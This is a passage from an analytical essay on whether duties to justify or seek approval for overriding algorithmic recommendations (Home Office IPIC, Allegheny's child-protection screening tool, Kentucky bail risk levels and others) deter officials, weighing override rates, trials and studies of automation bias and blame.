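Privacy International argues that the design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations. It asks what would stop officials with demanding targets and a backlog of cases from rubber-stamping recommendations, when examining one critically and rejecting it is much more work. Of that extra work, only the written explanation comes from rejecting the recommendation, because an official who accepts one after careful examination has also done the work of examining it.

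Accepting a recommendation also creates work, however. According to the Home Office's position, quoted in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), staff who accept a recommendation in IPIC must still enter the action in the main casework systems before it happens. Rejecting therefore adds work overall only if writing the explanation takes longer than taking the case forward. If the explanation takes two minutes and the entries take five, a tired official has a reason to reject. The balance could differ between types of action.

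The longer period for changing a rejection could also make officials either more or less willing to reject. An unsure official may be more willing, since she can still change a rejection after an acceptance would have become final. But the longer period also leaves more time for a rejection to be changed to an acceptance than for the reverse. Which effect is stronger depends on who makes the changes and why. The difference may not matter much if officials mostly correct their own mistakes, but rejecting would become less attractive if a manager searched recent rejections for cases to reopen.

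The Home Office replied that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the department encourages staff to reject those they consider inappropriate and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The lack of targets removes one possible pressure but not the one Privacy International describes, because an official who has to get through a certain number of cases in a week will prefer the faster answer even if nobody counts her rejections.

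The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool only indicates which case a caseworker should take up next and gives no advice on whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International replies that the training materials mention the settlement scheme for EU citizens, the conditions of immigration bail, and deportations. Wrongly accepting a recommendation matters more if it starts a removal, because the person may have little time to object, than if it only moves a file up the queue, where another official may catch the mistake later.

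The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's account, including the claim about encouraging rejections, which he considered evident from the user guides. But he was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, and he ruled that it could. The user guides contain the Home Office's instructions to staff, so they can't show how often officials reject a recommendation, or how often they would if rejecting took one click.

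Neither the Home Office's reply to the ICO nor Privacy International's analysis gives an acceptance rate. The Home Office checks IPIC once a year by drawing a random sample of data from a rule or feature. This could reveal a faulty rule, but not an official who accepted a recommendation she believed was wrong. The manuals establish an incentive, but nobody has measured its effect on decisions.

Having to give reasons should deter officials less from correcting plain data errors than from acting on their judgements about people, provided that they look closely enough to notice the errors. Privacy International mentions thousands of cases in which Home Office records had listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. An official who notices that the photograph shows someone else can explain in a sentence why she rejected the recommendation. She will find it harder to explain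 why a man whose record is accurate seems too ill to be a sensible priority.

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that "design nudges" and unclear, inconsistent guidance lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The second tool recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or move to a device that isn't fitted to the body. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the Home Office used it in more than 1,700 quarterly reviews over 80 days in 2023. That figure also doesn't show how often officials disagreed with the tool.

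In its complaint, Privacy International treats the ease of accepting a recommendation as a legal problem. Article 22(1) of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. Privacy International argues that the Home Office's human review is so inadequate that some of its decisions may count as solely automated, even though an official clicks to accept the recommendation. It has asked the Commissioner for an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with the two tools.

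Computer Weekly reported in its headline that the ICO was investigating, but it quoted no statement from the regulator. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's page on the complaint still gave no outcome. An earlier complaint by the group about GPS tagging led the ICO to act against the Home Office for failing to assess how intrusive the tags were. That action is a weak guide to this case because the ICO could reach its finding without deciding how officials respond to a form.

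### What a low override rate can prove

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. A computer assigned the profile from answers to 24 questions, and a counsellor could change it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Panoptykon attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected to the legal basis for collecting the data.

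In Spain, police officers who receive a report of violence by a partner or former partner fill in a questionnaire in a system called VioGén, which assigns the woman one of five levels of risk. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas Foundation, 2022) reported that officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the other 5% were all increases, and the records count any officer who thought the level too high as agreeing with it.

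The override rate is the share of cases in which officials disagree with the algorithm, multiplied by how often they act on a disagreement. Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. They might have disagreed with only those profiles and changed them all, in which case nothing deterred them from overriding. Or they might have disagreed with 20% of profiles and changed about one in 34 of those, in which case something deterred them almost every time. The rate alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, or show whether any deterrent was paperwork, a supervisor or a shortage of time.

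A very low override rate limits how much good human review can have done. Counsellors can't have corrected more than 0.58% of profiles by open overrides, even if every change they made was right. If the computer assigned the wrong profile to 10% of people (an invented figure), at least 94% of the errors went uncorrected. Whatever the reason counsellors made so few changes, this is a serious problem for a government that defends its tool by saying a human is in charge.

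To learn why its override rate is low, an agency could draw a random sample of accepted recommendations and have other officials decide the same cases without seeing the recommendation or having to fill in a form. If these officials nearly always reached the recommended decision, the low rate would mostly reflect agreement. If they often decided differently, something about the recommendation or the procedure would be reducing overrides.

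### A trial of written justification

The best causal evidence on requiring written reasons comes from medicine and involves no algorithm. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The trial covered visits for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help, such as the common cold and acute bronchitis. Clinical guidelines already advised against prescribing antibiotics for these infections, so clinicians who prescribed them were departing from a recommendation.

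The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one or several of three measures for 18 months. Under "accountable justification", clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection saw a prompt in the electronic record to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record as an antibiotic justification note. If they typed nothing, "no justification given" appeared instead. They could avoid both entries by cancelling the order. Under "suggested alternatives", clinicians saw a screen offering other treatments and did not have to give a reason. Under "peer comparison", they received emails telling them whether they were among the lowest prescribers.

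| Measure | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control practices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Requiring a note reduced prescribing by an estimated 7.0 points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 3 to 9. Prescribing fell by 11 points even in the control practices, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed a fall of 18 points to the note. Suggested alternatives, which also interrupted the order but required no reason, reduced prescribing by an estimated 5.0 points, though the researchers couldn't rule out an effect of zero. This hints that the explanation mattered more than the interruption, but the two estimates are too close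 together to establish it.

Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the practices for another year after the measures stopped. In practices where clinicians had had to justify their prescriptions, the rate of inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while in the control practices it continued to fall, from 14.2% to 11.8%. (The starting figures differ slightly from those in the original analysis.) The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6. This suggests that clinicians had been responding to the burden of justifying each prescription, or perhaps to a reminder that no longer appeared. If writing the notes had taught them to prescribe better, most of the improvement should have lasted.

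The trial shows that requiring a short written justification can change what trained professionals do, at least while the requirement is in force. It provides much less evidence about sound overrides, because the researchers chose diagnoses for which an antibiotic is almost never right, so nearly every prescription that the note deterred was a bad one. Ruth's recommendations are wrong more often than a recommendation against antibiotics would be for those diagnoses. The note stopped seven bad prescriptions in every hundred visits, but a similar note on a child-protection hotline might stop good overrides as well as bad ones, and the trial can't show in what proportion. Clinicians who decided not to prescribe also had less work to do, whereas following a recommendation to investigate doesn't save an official work.

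### Accountability and better judgement

Psychologists have studied more directly whether people think better when they expect to explain themselves. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was usually but not always right. Students who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had failed to flag, and followed fewer of its wrong directions, than students who weren't held accountable. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as responding quickly, didn't have this benefit.

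Accountability made the students less inclined to follow a machine, whereas the worry about Ruth's form is that it makes officials more inclined to. The students had to answer for their decisions whether or not they followed the aid, so accountability gave them a reason to check it and made departing from it little or no harder. An IPIC official answers in writing only if she rejects the recommendation, which gives her less reason to check it. The experiment therefore supports accountability for decisions in general, but offers little support for a form that only dissenters fill in.

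Better checking would also probably help Ruth less than it helped the students, who could see at once from their instruments that the aid was wrong.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. Before deciding, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy and has views they don't know. They tend to move towards what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

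A recommendation makes the known-audience problem hard to avoid. Ruth has just seen the county's on-screen recommendation to investigate when she writes her paragraph for the county, so she has a good idea of what its managers would like. A county could weaken that signal by showing through its conduct that it values well-argued disagreement. The Home Office's encouragement to reject recommendations might also help if officials believe it.

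Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish accountability for process (how one reached a decision) from accountability for outcome (how the decision turned out). In an experiment by Simonson and Staw (1992), students had backed a product that was doing badly and had to decide how much more money to put into it. Those who expected to be evaluated on their decision process put in less than those who expected to be evaluated on the results. People accountable for outcomes have a reason to keep defending an earlier choice in the hope that it will succeed. Lerner and Tetlock found that process accountability generally led to more balanced use of evidence.

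On this evidence, Ruth's form looks better than an inquiry that begins only after a child is hurt. She writes before the outcome is known, so a fair reader can judge her reasoning on what she knew that day. However, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) found in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* that process accountability pushed people towards standard practice, while outcome accountability pushed them away from it. The first can lead to what they call "mindless conformity", and the second to "reckless deviation". If Ruth's managers regard following the score as good process, asking about her process will increase compliance without necessarily improving her judgement. If they regard ringing the school as good process, the same form could lead to more checks and more corrective overrides.

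### Departures from sentencing guidelines

Judges had to write down their reasons long before hotline screeners did. Maryland's sentencing guidelines are advisory. A worksheet turns points for the offence and the defendant's criminal record into a recommended range, and a judge who sentences outside it is supposed to note the reason on the worksheet. Most judges who stay within such a range may agree with it, because the guidelines recommend harsher sentences for worse crimes, which judges would impose anyway.

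Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) avoided this problem in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* by using errors in sentencing worksheets. The people who fill in the worksheets sometimes make arithmetic mistakes or read the wrong cell of a table. The researchers worked out the correct recommendation from each worksheet and compared it with the one the judge had received. Because of these errors, two defendants with the same offence and the same record could have different recommendations. Sentences moved with the mistaken recommendations.

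Judges' prior agreement with the recommendation can't explain that result, because the mistake added no information about the case. The recommendation itself changed the sentences. However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of having to write a reason. A judge who didn't notice the error may have trusted the range to reflect the guidelines, or used it as a starting point without thinking about having to explain a departure. A judge who did notice could have had the worksheet corrected, and would then have had no departure to explain. The result measures the total effect of an official number, and the duty to explain is one part of that effect.

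Until 2005 the US federal sentencing guidelines were binding, with limited exceptions, and a judge who went outside the guideline range had to give specific reasons in writing. In *United States v. Booker* the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. In later cases it told appeal courts to defer more to trial judges and allowed judges to depart from a guideline because they disagreed with its policy. Judges still had to give written reasons for going outside the range. According to the US Sentencing Commission, the share of sentences within the range fell from about 72% shortly before these changes to 46% in 2014. Prosecutors had asked for many of the lower sentences, so the fall overstates how much judges changed their sentencing on their own.

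Judges still had to write reasons, so if that requirement had been the main thing keeping them within the range, adherence should have changed little. But the law on appeals had changed, so an appeal court was less likely to send the sentence back, and a judge could now give reasons that the court would once have rejected.

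## Needing a supervisor's approval

If Ruth needed her supervisor's approval to close the call, she would have to give her reasons before acting, unlike a judge, whose reasons an appeal court reads after sentencing. The call would stay open until the supervisor agreed. An approval rule therefore imposes most of the burden of a written explanation, and adds waiting, a possible refusal and scrutiny from her supervisor. But it can make overriding easier, because the supervisor shares the decision.

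Ruth can ask for approval only when a supervisor is free, whereas she can write a paragraph at any time. If she has to wait forty minutes, she may send an investigator just to finish with the call. The wait depends on who is on shift, so the same override might be quick on a Tuesday morning and slow on a Saturday night.

If the supervisor refuses, Ruth's effort in asking is wasted, as in the model. Asking also shows Ruth's judgement to the person who assesses her work. Nobody may ever read a form she files, but her supervisor hears every request, including those the supervisor refuses. If Ruth has already asked three times this week, she may worry about looking careless or difficult and save further requests for the clearest cases. Each request is then harder to make than the last, whereas k is constant in the model.

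A supervisor who approves an override shares responsibility for it. El Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig (2019) argue in *Shared Responsibility in Collective Decisions* that people decide together partly to shield themselves from regret, stress and punishment if things go wrong. Ruth's blame cost of 2 lowered her threshold for closing the call from 0.25 to 0.167. Suppose that approval halves this blame cost and that the supervisor always agrees. If asking costs Ruth 0.1, her threshold becomes (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 3 + 1), or 0.18, so she closes some calls that she would have investigated if deciding alone. If asking costs 0.3, her threshold falls to 0.14, and the approval requirement deters her from closing some calls. The reduced blame and the cost of asking cancel out when asking costs one sixth.

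The supervisor takes on the blame that Ruth sheds, however, so a supervisor who is afraid of an inquiry will refuse more often.

A second person may not catch mistakes either. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that pairs of people on a simulated flight were as likely as people working alone to follow an automated aid's wrong directions. Both members of a pair could see the instruments, while a supervisor who has heard only Ruth's summary of the call has less information than they did.

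### The hotline in Allegheny County

The best-documented approval rule covers the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. In August 2016 the county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for reports ("referrals") that it may investigate or close, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. State law requires it to investigate the more serious allegations whatever the tool's score.

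The first version of the tool had two statistical models. One estimated the chance that a judge would place a child outside the home within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Staff saw one number, the highest score of either kind for any child on the referral.

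A referral received the label "mandatory screen-in" if any child on it had a placement score of 18 or more. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county set the cut-off to capture as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury. Staff could still close a labelled referral, but only with a supervisor's approval. The other model, which scored the risk of another report, did not affect the label, so a family could have a 19 from that model on the screen and no label if the placement score was only 15.

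De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, 19 months before the tool was introduced and 17 months after. They left out referrals without a score, those that the law required staff to investigate, and those about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals, with 27,575 records of individual children. They also calculated which of the earlier referrals would have received the label if the tool had existed.

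Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated 58% of the referrals that would have carried the label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of those that should have carried it. Because of a software fault, the label didn't always appear when it should have. Staff investigated only 66% of the referrals on which it did appear and closed the other third, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, so the rule was far from making the decision automatic.

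It's less clear who bore this burden. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe call workers who decided for themselves unless the label required them to go to a supervisor. But according to *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation by Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm the county hired, supervisors made all the decisions before the tool arrived. Afterwards, call screeners recommended a decision, and the supervisor approved or changed it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also says that only supervisors decide whether to investigate.

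On this account, a screener needed her supervisor's agreement to close any call, labelled or not, so that requirement was not a cost of overriding the algorithm. The label added a default of "investigate", which the supervisor could override only with a written justification that the county would review. The cost therefore fell mainly on the supervisor and was closer to a duty to give reasons than to a need for permission. It could still have affected screeners indirectly, since a supervisor may be less willing to agree to close a call if she has to justify it in writing.

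Talking to a supervisor was also a normal part of the job. Nine of the 18 screeners who answered a 2017 survey by Hornby Zeller Associates said they notified a supervisor when a score looked wrong. Asking for permission is probably easier in such an office than in one where staff approach a manager only when something has gone wrong.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

Some of the tool's queries to the county's live databases wrongly returned zeros, so the software could treat a family with a long history as if it had none and calculate too low a score. Other scores were wrong because they relied on details that staff later corrected, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. In a 2022 reanalysis, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. The displayed score was too low in 53% of referrals, correct in 22% and too high in 24%, though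 most of the errors were small.

No one could ethically give hotline staff false scores as an experiment, so the fault provided a rare test. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff decisions tracked the correct score better than the displayed one. If staff had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated referrals with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether the score was right or wrong. Instead, among referrals that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The investigators who then visited the families never saw the scores. They accepted more than half of the first group for services but only 15% of the second, so staff had good grounds for treating the two groups differently.

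However, most of this success came when staff overrode low scores, which required no exceptional approval under the rules at the time. The approval rule applied to the opposite error, when a referral wrongly received the label. Staff investigated 57% of those referrals, compared with 66% of all labelled referrals. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as evidence that staff were more likely to override the label when it was wrong.

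The reanalysis found only 41 referrals with a mistaken label. If the original sample had about as many, the margin of error around the 57% is about 15 percentage points either way, and 66% is well within that range. The data therefore don't establish that staff could tell mistaken labels from correct ones.

In the reanalysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared these 41 referrals with similar ones that had no label, accounting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. They estimated that a mistaken label and an inflated score together multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4. The investigations that followed seemed less likely to lead to services or to a reopened case. Neither result met their standard for statistical significance, but they regard both as a hint that the approval requirement caused some needless investigations.

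The two findings are compatible. Staff may have resisted mistaken labels more often than correct ones and still have investigated some families they would have left alone without the label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff noticed so many errors partly because they could still consult information from the call and the county's records, which held the correct history even when the score didn't reflect it. Staff had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. The researchers couldn't test either explanation because they were studying past decisions and couldn't withhold the records from some screeners or train others only with the tool. They ask whether staff hired later would do as well. This question will matter more over time because fewer of the county's screeners will have worked without a score.

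Some staff may have avoided the errors by not using the tool. In the 2017 survey, three screeners who didn't use the score said they had formed their recommendation before generating the score. Such a screener will often agree with the correct score, because the model summarises records she has read, but she isn't correcting the tool's errors. Some staff must have used the tool, since decisions moved closer to the scores after August 2016.

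### How much the approval rule contributed

A high placement score produced the label and usually a high number on the screen as well, so either could have caused the rise from 58% to 71%. The fault partly separates the two effects, because it removed the label from many referrals that should have had it. After the tool was introduced, 2,849 referrals should have carried the label, but only 891 (31%) did, according to the appendix of the reanalysis.

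In the reanalysis, which used a somewhat different sample, the investigation rate for referrals that should have carried the label rose from 65% to 77%. Most of that rise must have had a cause other than the label. If staff would otherwise have investigated 65% of both the labelled and the unlabelled referrals, investigating all 891 labelled ones would have raised the overall rate to only 76%. In fact, staff closed many of the labelled referrals, and De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the investigation rate was about the same with the label as without it.

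The label may still have had an effect. The fault didn't affect families at random, and those whose scores were too low turned out to need services more often than others with the same correct score. If the referrals that lost the label were more worrying on other grounds, equal investigation rates could hide an effect of the label. The researchers partly allow for this by including a separate term in their statistical model for scores that were too low. In that model, losing the label reduces the odds of an investigation by about a fifth. From a starting rate of 77%, that is a fall of about 4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1 to 7.

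This estimate is fragile because 86% of the referrals that lost the label also displayed a score that was too low, so the two effects are hard to separate. It also reflects the effect of everything that came with the label, including the word "mandatory".

The same data may allow a cleaner comparison. In 498 referrals, the displayed score was correct and the label appeared, while in another 223 the score was correct but the label was missing. All of these families had a displayed score of 18 or higher, so the difference between the two groups' investigation rates would be much closer to the effect of the label alone. The main analysis doesn't report the two rates separately.

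The score itself is the most likely cause of the rest of the rise. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most referrals without their label still showed a fairly high score, which would have alerted staff to the family's history. They add that the tool may have led staff to give more weight to such history in general.

Other changes in the office could also have contributed. The original study reports no apparent change in county policy around the time the tool arrived, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) lists several. Screeners began to recommend decisions. The county also changed which families must receive a home visit before staff decide whether to investigate. It had required a visit for any household with a child under 7, but it lowered the age to 4 and added families with four or more uninvestigated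 referrals in two years. The reanalysis found that decisions in 2015 and in early 2016 followed the scores in much the same way, which is evidence against a gradual trend but doesn't rule out effects from changes made when the tool was introduced.

The number of investigators also limited what staff could do. In the original study, the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many referrals as its resources allow. When staff investigated more high-scoring families, they had to investigate fewer of the others. In the reanalysis, the investigation rate for referrals that should not have carried the label fell from 61% to 49%.

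When an office doesn't have enough investigators, staff have to close some calls they would rather pursue, and closing a call without a label takes less work because it doesn't need a supervisor's approval. The approval rule can then determine which family gets the investigator, even if it wouldn't have deterred anyone from closing a labeled call in a quieter week. In a county with spare investigators, the rule might instead raise the total number of investigations.

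The published figures also don't show how often supervisors refused. Suppose staff close 34 of every 100 labelled referrals. If supervisors approve every request, screeners ask 34 times and let the other 66 referrals go to investigation, because they agree with the label or don't think it worth asking. If supervisors refuse half the requests, screeners ask 68 times, and refusals account for 34 of the 66 investigations. In the first case any pressure comes from having to ask, and in the second mostly from the supervisors' judgement. The county could probably tell these apart by comparing the screeners' recommendations with the final decisions.

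### Comparing scores just above and below 18

A family with a placement score of 17 is usually at only slightly less risk than one with an 18, but only the second gets the label. If the investigation rate rose gently from 14 to 17 and then jumped at 18, the difference in risk would not easily explain the jump, and researchers could attribute it to the label and the rules attached to it. They still couldn't separate the effect of the approval requirement from that of the default or the word "mandatory", since all three begin at the same score.

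De-Arteaga and colleagues considered this method but rejected it. It works best when the underlying score varies smoothly, so that researchers can compare almost identical families. The tool's inputs aren't continuous, so its estimates move in steps, and families just below the cut-off may differ in important ways from those just above it.

The county's evaluators compared the periods before and after the tool was introduced. A review of the research by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes no comparison around the cut-off. Even a rough one would be informative. If the rate at 18 were no higher than the rate at 17, it would be hard to argue that the approval rule had a large effect.

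### Later rules and override rates

In November 2018, the county replaced the first version of the tool with a second that predicts only placement outside the home. The second version also added a default for low scores, so overriding now takes extra effort whether the score is high or low.

| Rules | Default of "investigate" | Default of "close" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Placement score of 18 or more | None |
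| Second version, as of April 2019 | Score of 18 or more and a child under 16 | Score of 10 or less and every child 12 or older |
| As of April 2024 | Score of 18 or more and a child under 16 | Score of 12 or less and every child 7 or older |

A supervisor can override either default. In its 2019 answers, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that overriding the high-risk default requires supporting documentation. It describes the low-risk default as similar and says that staff must override it to investigate.

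The low-risk default makes it harder for staff to make the kind of override that worked so well during the software fault. If the databases returned false zeros today, a family with a serious history could fall below the cut-off, and the system would propose closing the call. Staff would have to override the default to investigate. They would also have less to alert them. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the screen now displays "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" in these cases instead of a number. A screener who knows the family well might notice that a score of 11 was too low, but the label gives her less to check. Apart from cases involving older scores or more serious faults, the rule could also save a good deal of wasted effort, since staff used to investigate about 30% of the lowest-scoring referrals.

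Nearly all the published override rates for high scores come from the first version. The county reported that supervisors investigated 63% of labelled referrals in the first full year and 61% between December 2016 and November 2018, so they closed 37% and 39%. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figure of 66% investigated implies that supervisors closed 34%. These figures cover different periods, and the researchers excluded some referrals that the county may have counted. The 2024 review also cites a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the labels. The review gives no rate for the current rules and says only that supervisors override the defaults "regularly".

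The county concluded in 2019 that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", and it was considering a stronger approach. It explained that many of the children with labels were older, and that the allegations about them didn't feel like abuse or neglect to staff. These children scored high because of their long histories with the county's services, and hospital records confirmed that they faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. Staff may have accepted that the risk was real but doubted that a child-protection investigation was the right response. Requiring a written justification wouldn't deter many such overrides, since the supervisor would have an easy reason to give.

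Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, found signs of a larger effect under the second version. They compared about 20,000 children from referrals between October 2019 and March 2021 with about 31,000 from before the first tool. The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points overall, mostly because of a substantial increase among high-risk-protocol referrals. The share of investigations that led to services fell by 8 points. The default could have caused this by producing needless investigations, but the share also fell for the abuse allegations that the tool doesn't cover, so at least part of the fall probably had another cause. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince couldn't fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of other policy changes or the pandemic.

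Under the newer rules, a family that scores 19 gets the high-risk default only if it has a child under 16. Researchers could therefore also study the default by comparing families whose youngest child is 15 with families whose youngest is 16. This comparison wouldn't isolate the need for an override either, because staff may treat the two ages slightly differently anyway, and the screen would show a number for one group and words for the other.

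The tool remains in use. In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' webpage *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described staff as using the score alongside their own experience and expertise, but gave no override rates.

### Approval for an action or for a disagreement

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of outcomes such as violent reoffending. Staff consider the rating when deciding whether to support temporary leave or parole. Under Spanish law, a supervisory judge must authorise most longer periods of leave and decides on parole.

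Staff who support leave for a prisoner need the judge's approval whether RisCanvi rates the prisoner low or high. The requirement makes it harder to deviate from RisCanvi only to the extent that the judge is harder to persuade when the rating is high. Allegheny's original rule was more closely tied to the tool, since it added a requirement for closing a call only if the placement score was 18 or more.

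This difference also affects who can defend their decision if a prisoner reoffends. Without the judge, a prison psychologist who supported leave for a prisoner rated low-risk could cite the rating, but a colleague who supported leave for one rated high-risk could not. If the judge has approved the leave, both can say that someone else examined the case and agreed. This helps the colleague who went against the rating more, so needing approval may reduce the blame she risks even though it adds to her work.

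## Blame and discipline when an override goes wrong

A recommendation can shield an official from blame much as a supervisor's approval does, because someone else wrote it. If Ruth closes a call against the county's recommendation and a child is later harmed, she cannot shift the blame to anyone else, and the score she overrode is on file.

The argument that officials comply because they fear blame has three premises. The first is that bad outcomes come to light. The second is that whoever wrote the recommendation takes some of the blame if the official followed it. The third is that an official who overrode the recommendation gets more blame than if she had received none. If the first premise holds, either of the others is enough to create a deviation cost.

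Bad outcomes come to light mainly when an official was too lenient. Albright cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. This suggests that judges pay attention to publicity about such arrests.

Albright supports the other two premises with anecdotes. During recent attempts at bail reform in New York City, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, though a binding law is a better excuse than a recommendation. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal over the low bail set for a man who later killed, and critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. They would probably have been angry anyway, but they could also cite the assessment in their argument.

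Some professionals don't expect following a machine to protect them from blame. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist said that a colleague who trusted the system would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. Other doctors in the same interviews worried about their legal position if they departed from the system's advice. If a doctor expects equal blame whether she follows the system or overrides it, even a strong fear of blame gives her no reason to follow it.

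### Kentucky's release recommendations

Albright's study of Kentucky tests whether protection from blame changes decisions. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could choose whether to mention the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), and the judge decided on bail within minutes. From 8 June 2011, the officer had to mention the level, and the law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge could still set money bail by giving a brief reason.

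If recommendations influence judges only by informing them about risk, the law should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn a defendant's risk level, which automatically determined the recommendation. If recommendations also reduce the consequences judges face for a visible mistake, judges should have released more low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and about as many high-risk defendants as before.

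This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the protection in Albright's model. Suppose half of the defendants who receive money bail stay in jail. The judge counts each detention as a loss of 1, and misconduct (a crime or missed hearing) by someone released without money bail as a loss of 5. Her average loss from money bail is then 0.5, so she releases a defendant without it if the probability of misconduct is at most 0.10. If the recommendation halves her blame, the loss from misconduct falls to 2.5 and she accepts a probability of up to 0.20.

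In this model, a judge who overrides the recommendation by setting money bail runs no added risk. If the defendant commits a crime anyway, the public thinks she was right to be strict. She still has an incentive to comply, because overriding means giving up the protection that following the recommendation would give her. The Kentucky results therefore provide evidence about whether following a recommendation protects officials, but very little about whether the public punishes overrides.

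Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions made between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013, a period in which the state calculated the scores the same way. The 2011 law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

One of the study's two designs compares the change in release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. The release rate rose by about 15 percentage points more for the low- and moderate-risk group, an increase of about 50% over the starting rate of 31%. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. But judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

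The other design compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off score of 14. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail. But judges also heard "moderate" for those just below and "high" for those just above, and more of those just above had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in release was 6.5 percentage points. Albright subtracts the earlier gap from the later one, which leaves about 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Since only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got release without money bail, this is an increase of about 40%.

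Both figures are upper bounds, because some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law made officers mention them. To estimate how often judges had used the levels before then, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that boundary changed the rate of release without money bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. If judges who heard the levels responded to them equally in both periods, judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. On that basis, the recommendation's own effect near the cut-off was between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%. Albright's earlier draft, from March 2024, put the increase at 50%.

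The lower figure depends heavily on the 80%. If judges had used the levels in only half of the earlier cases, the same calculation would allow for an effect of zero. The range also omits sampling error, which is considerable because the data cover less than three months before the law.

Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of 0, meaning no convictions, missed hearings or other risk factors. A judge doesn't need a label to see that such a person is low-risk. Yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group too, from 66%. This increase is hard to explain as judges learning something new about the risk.

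### Other explanations for the rise

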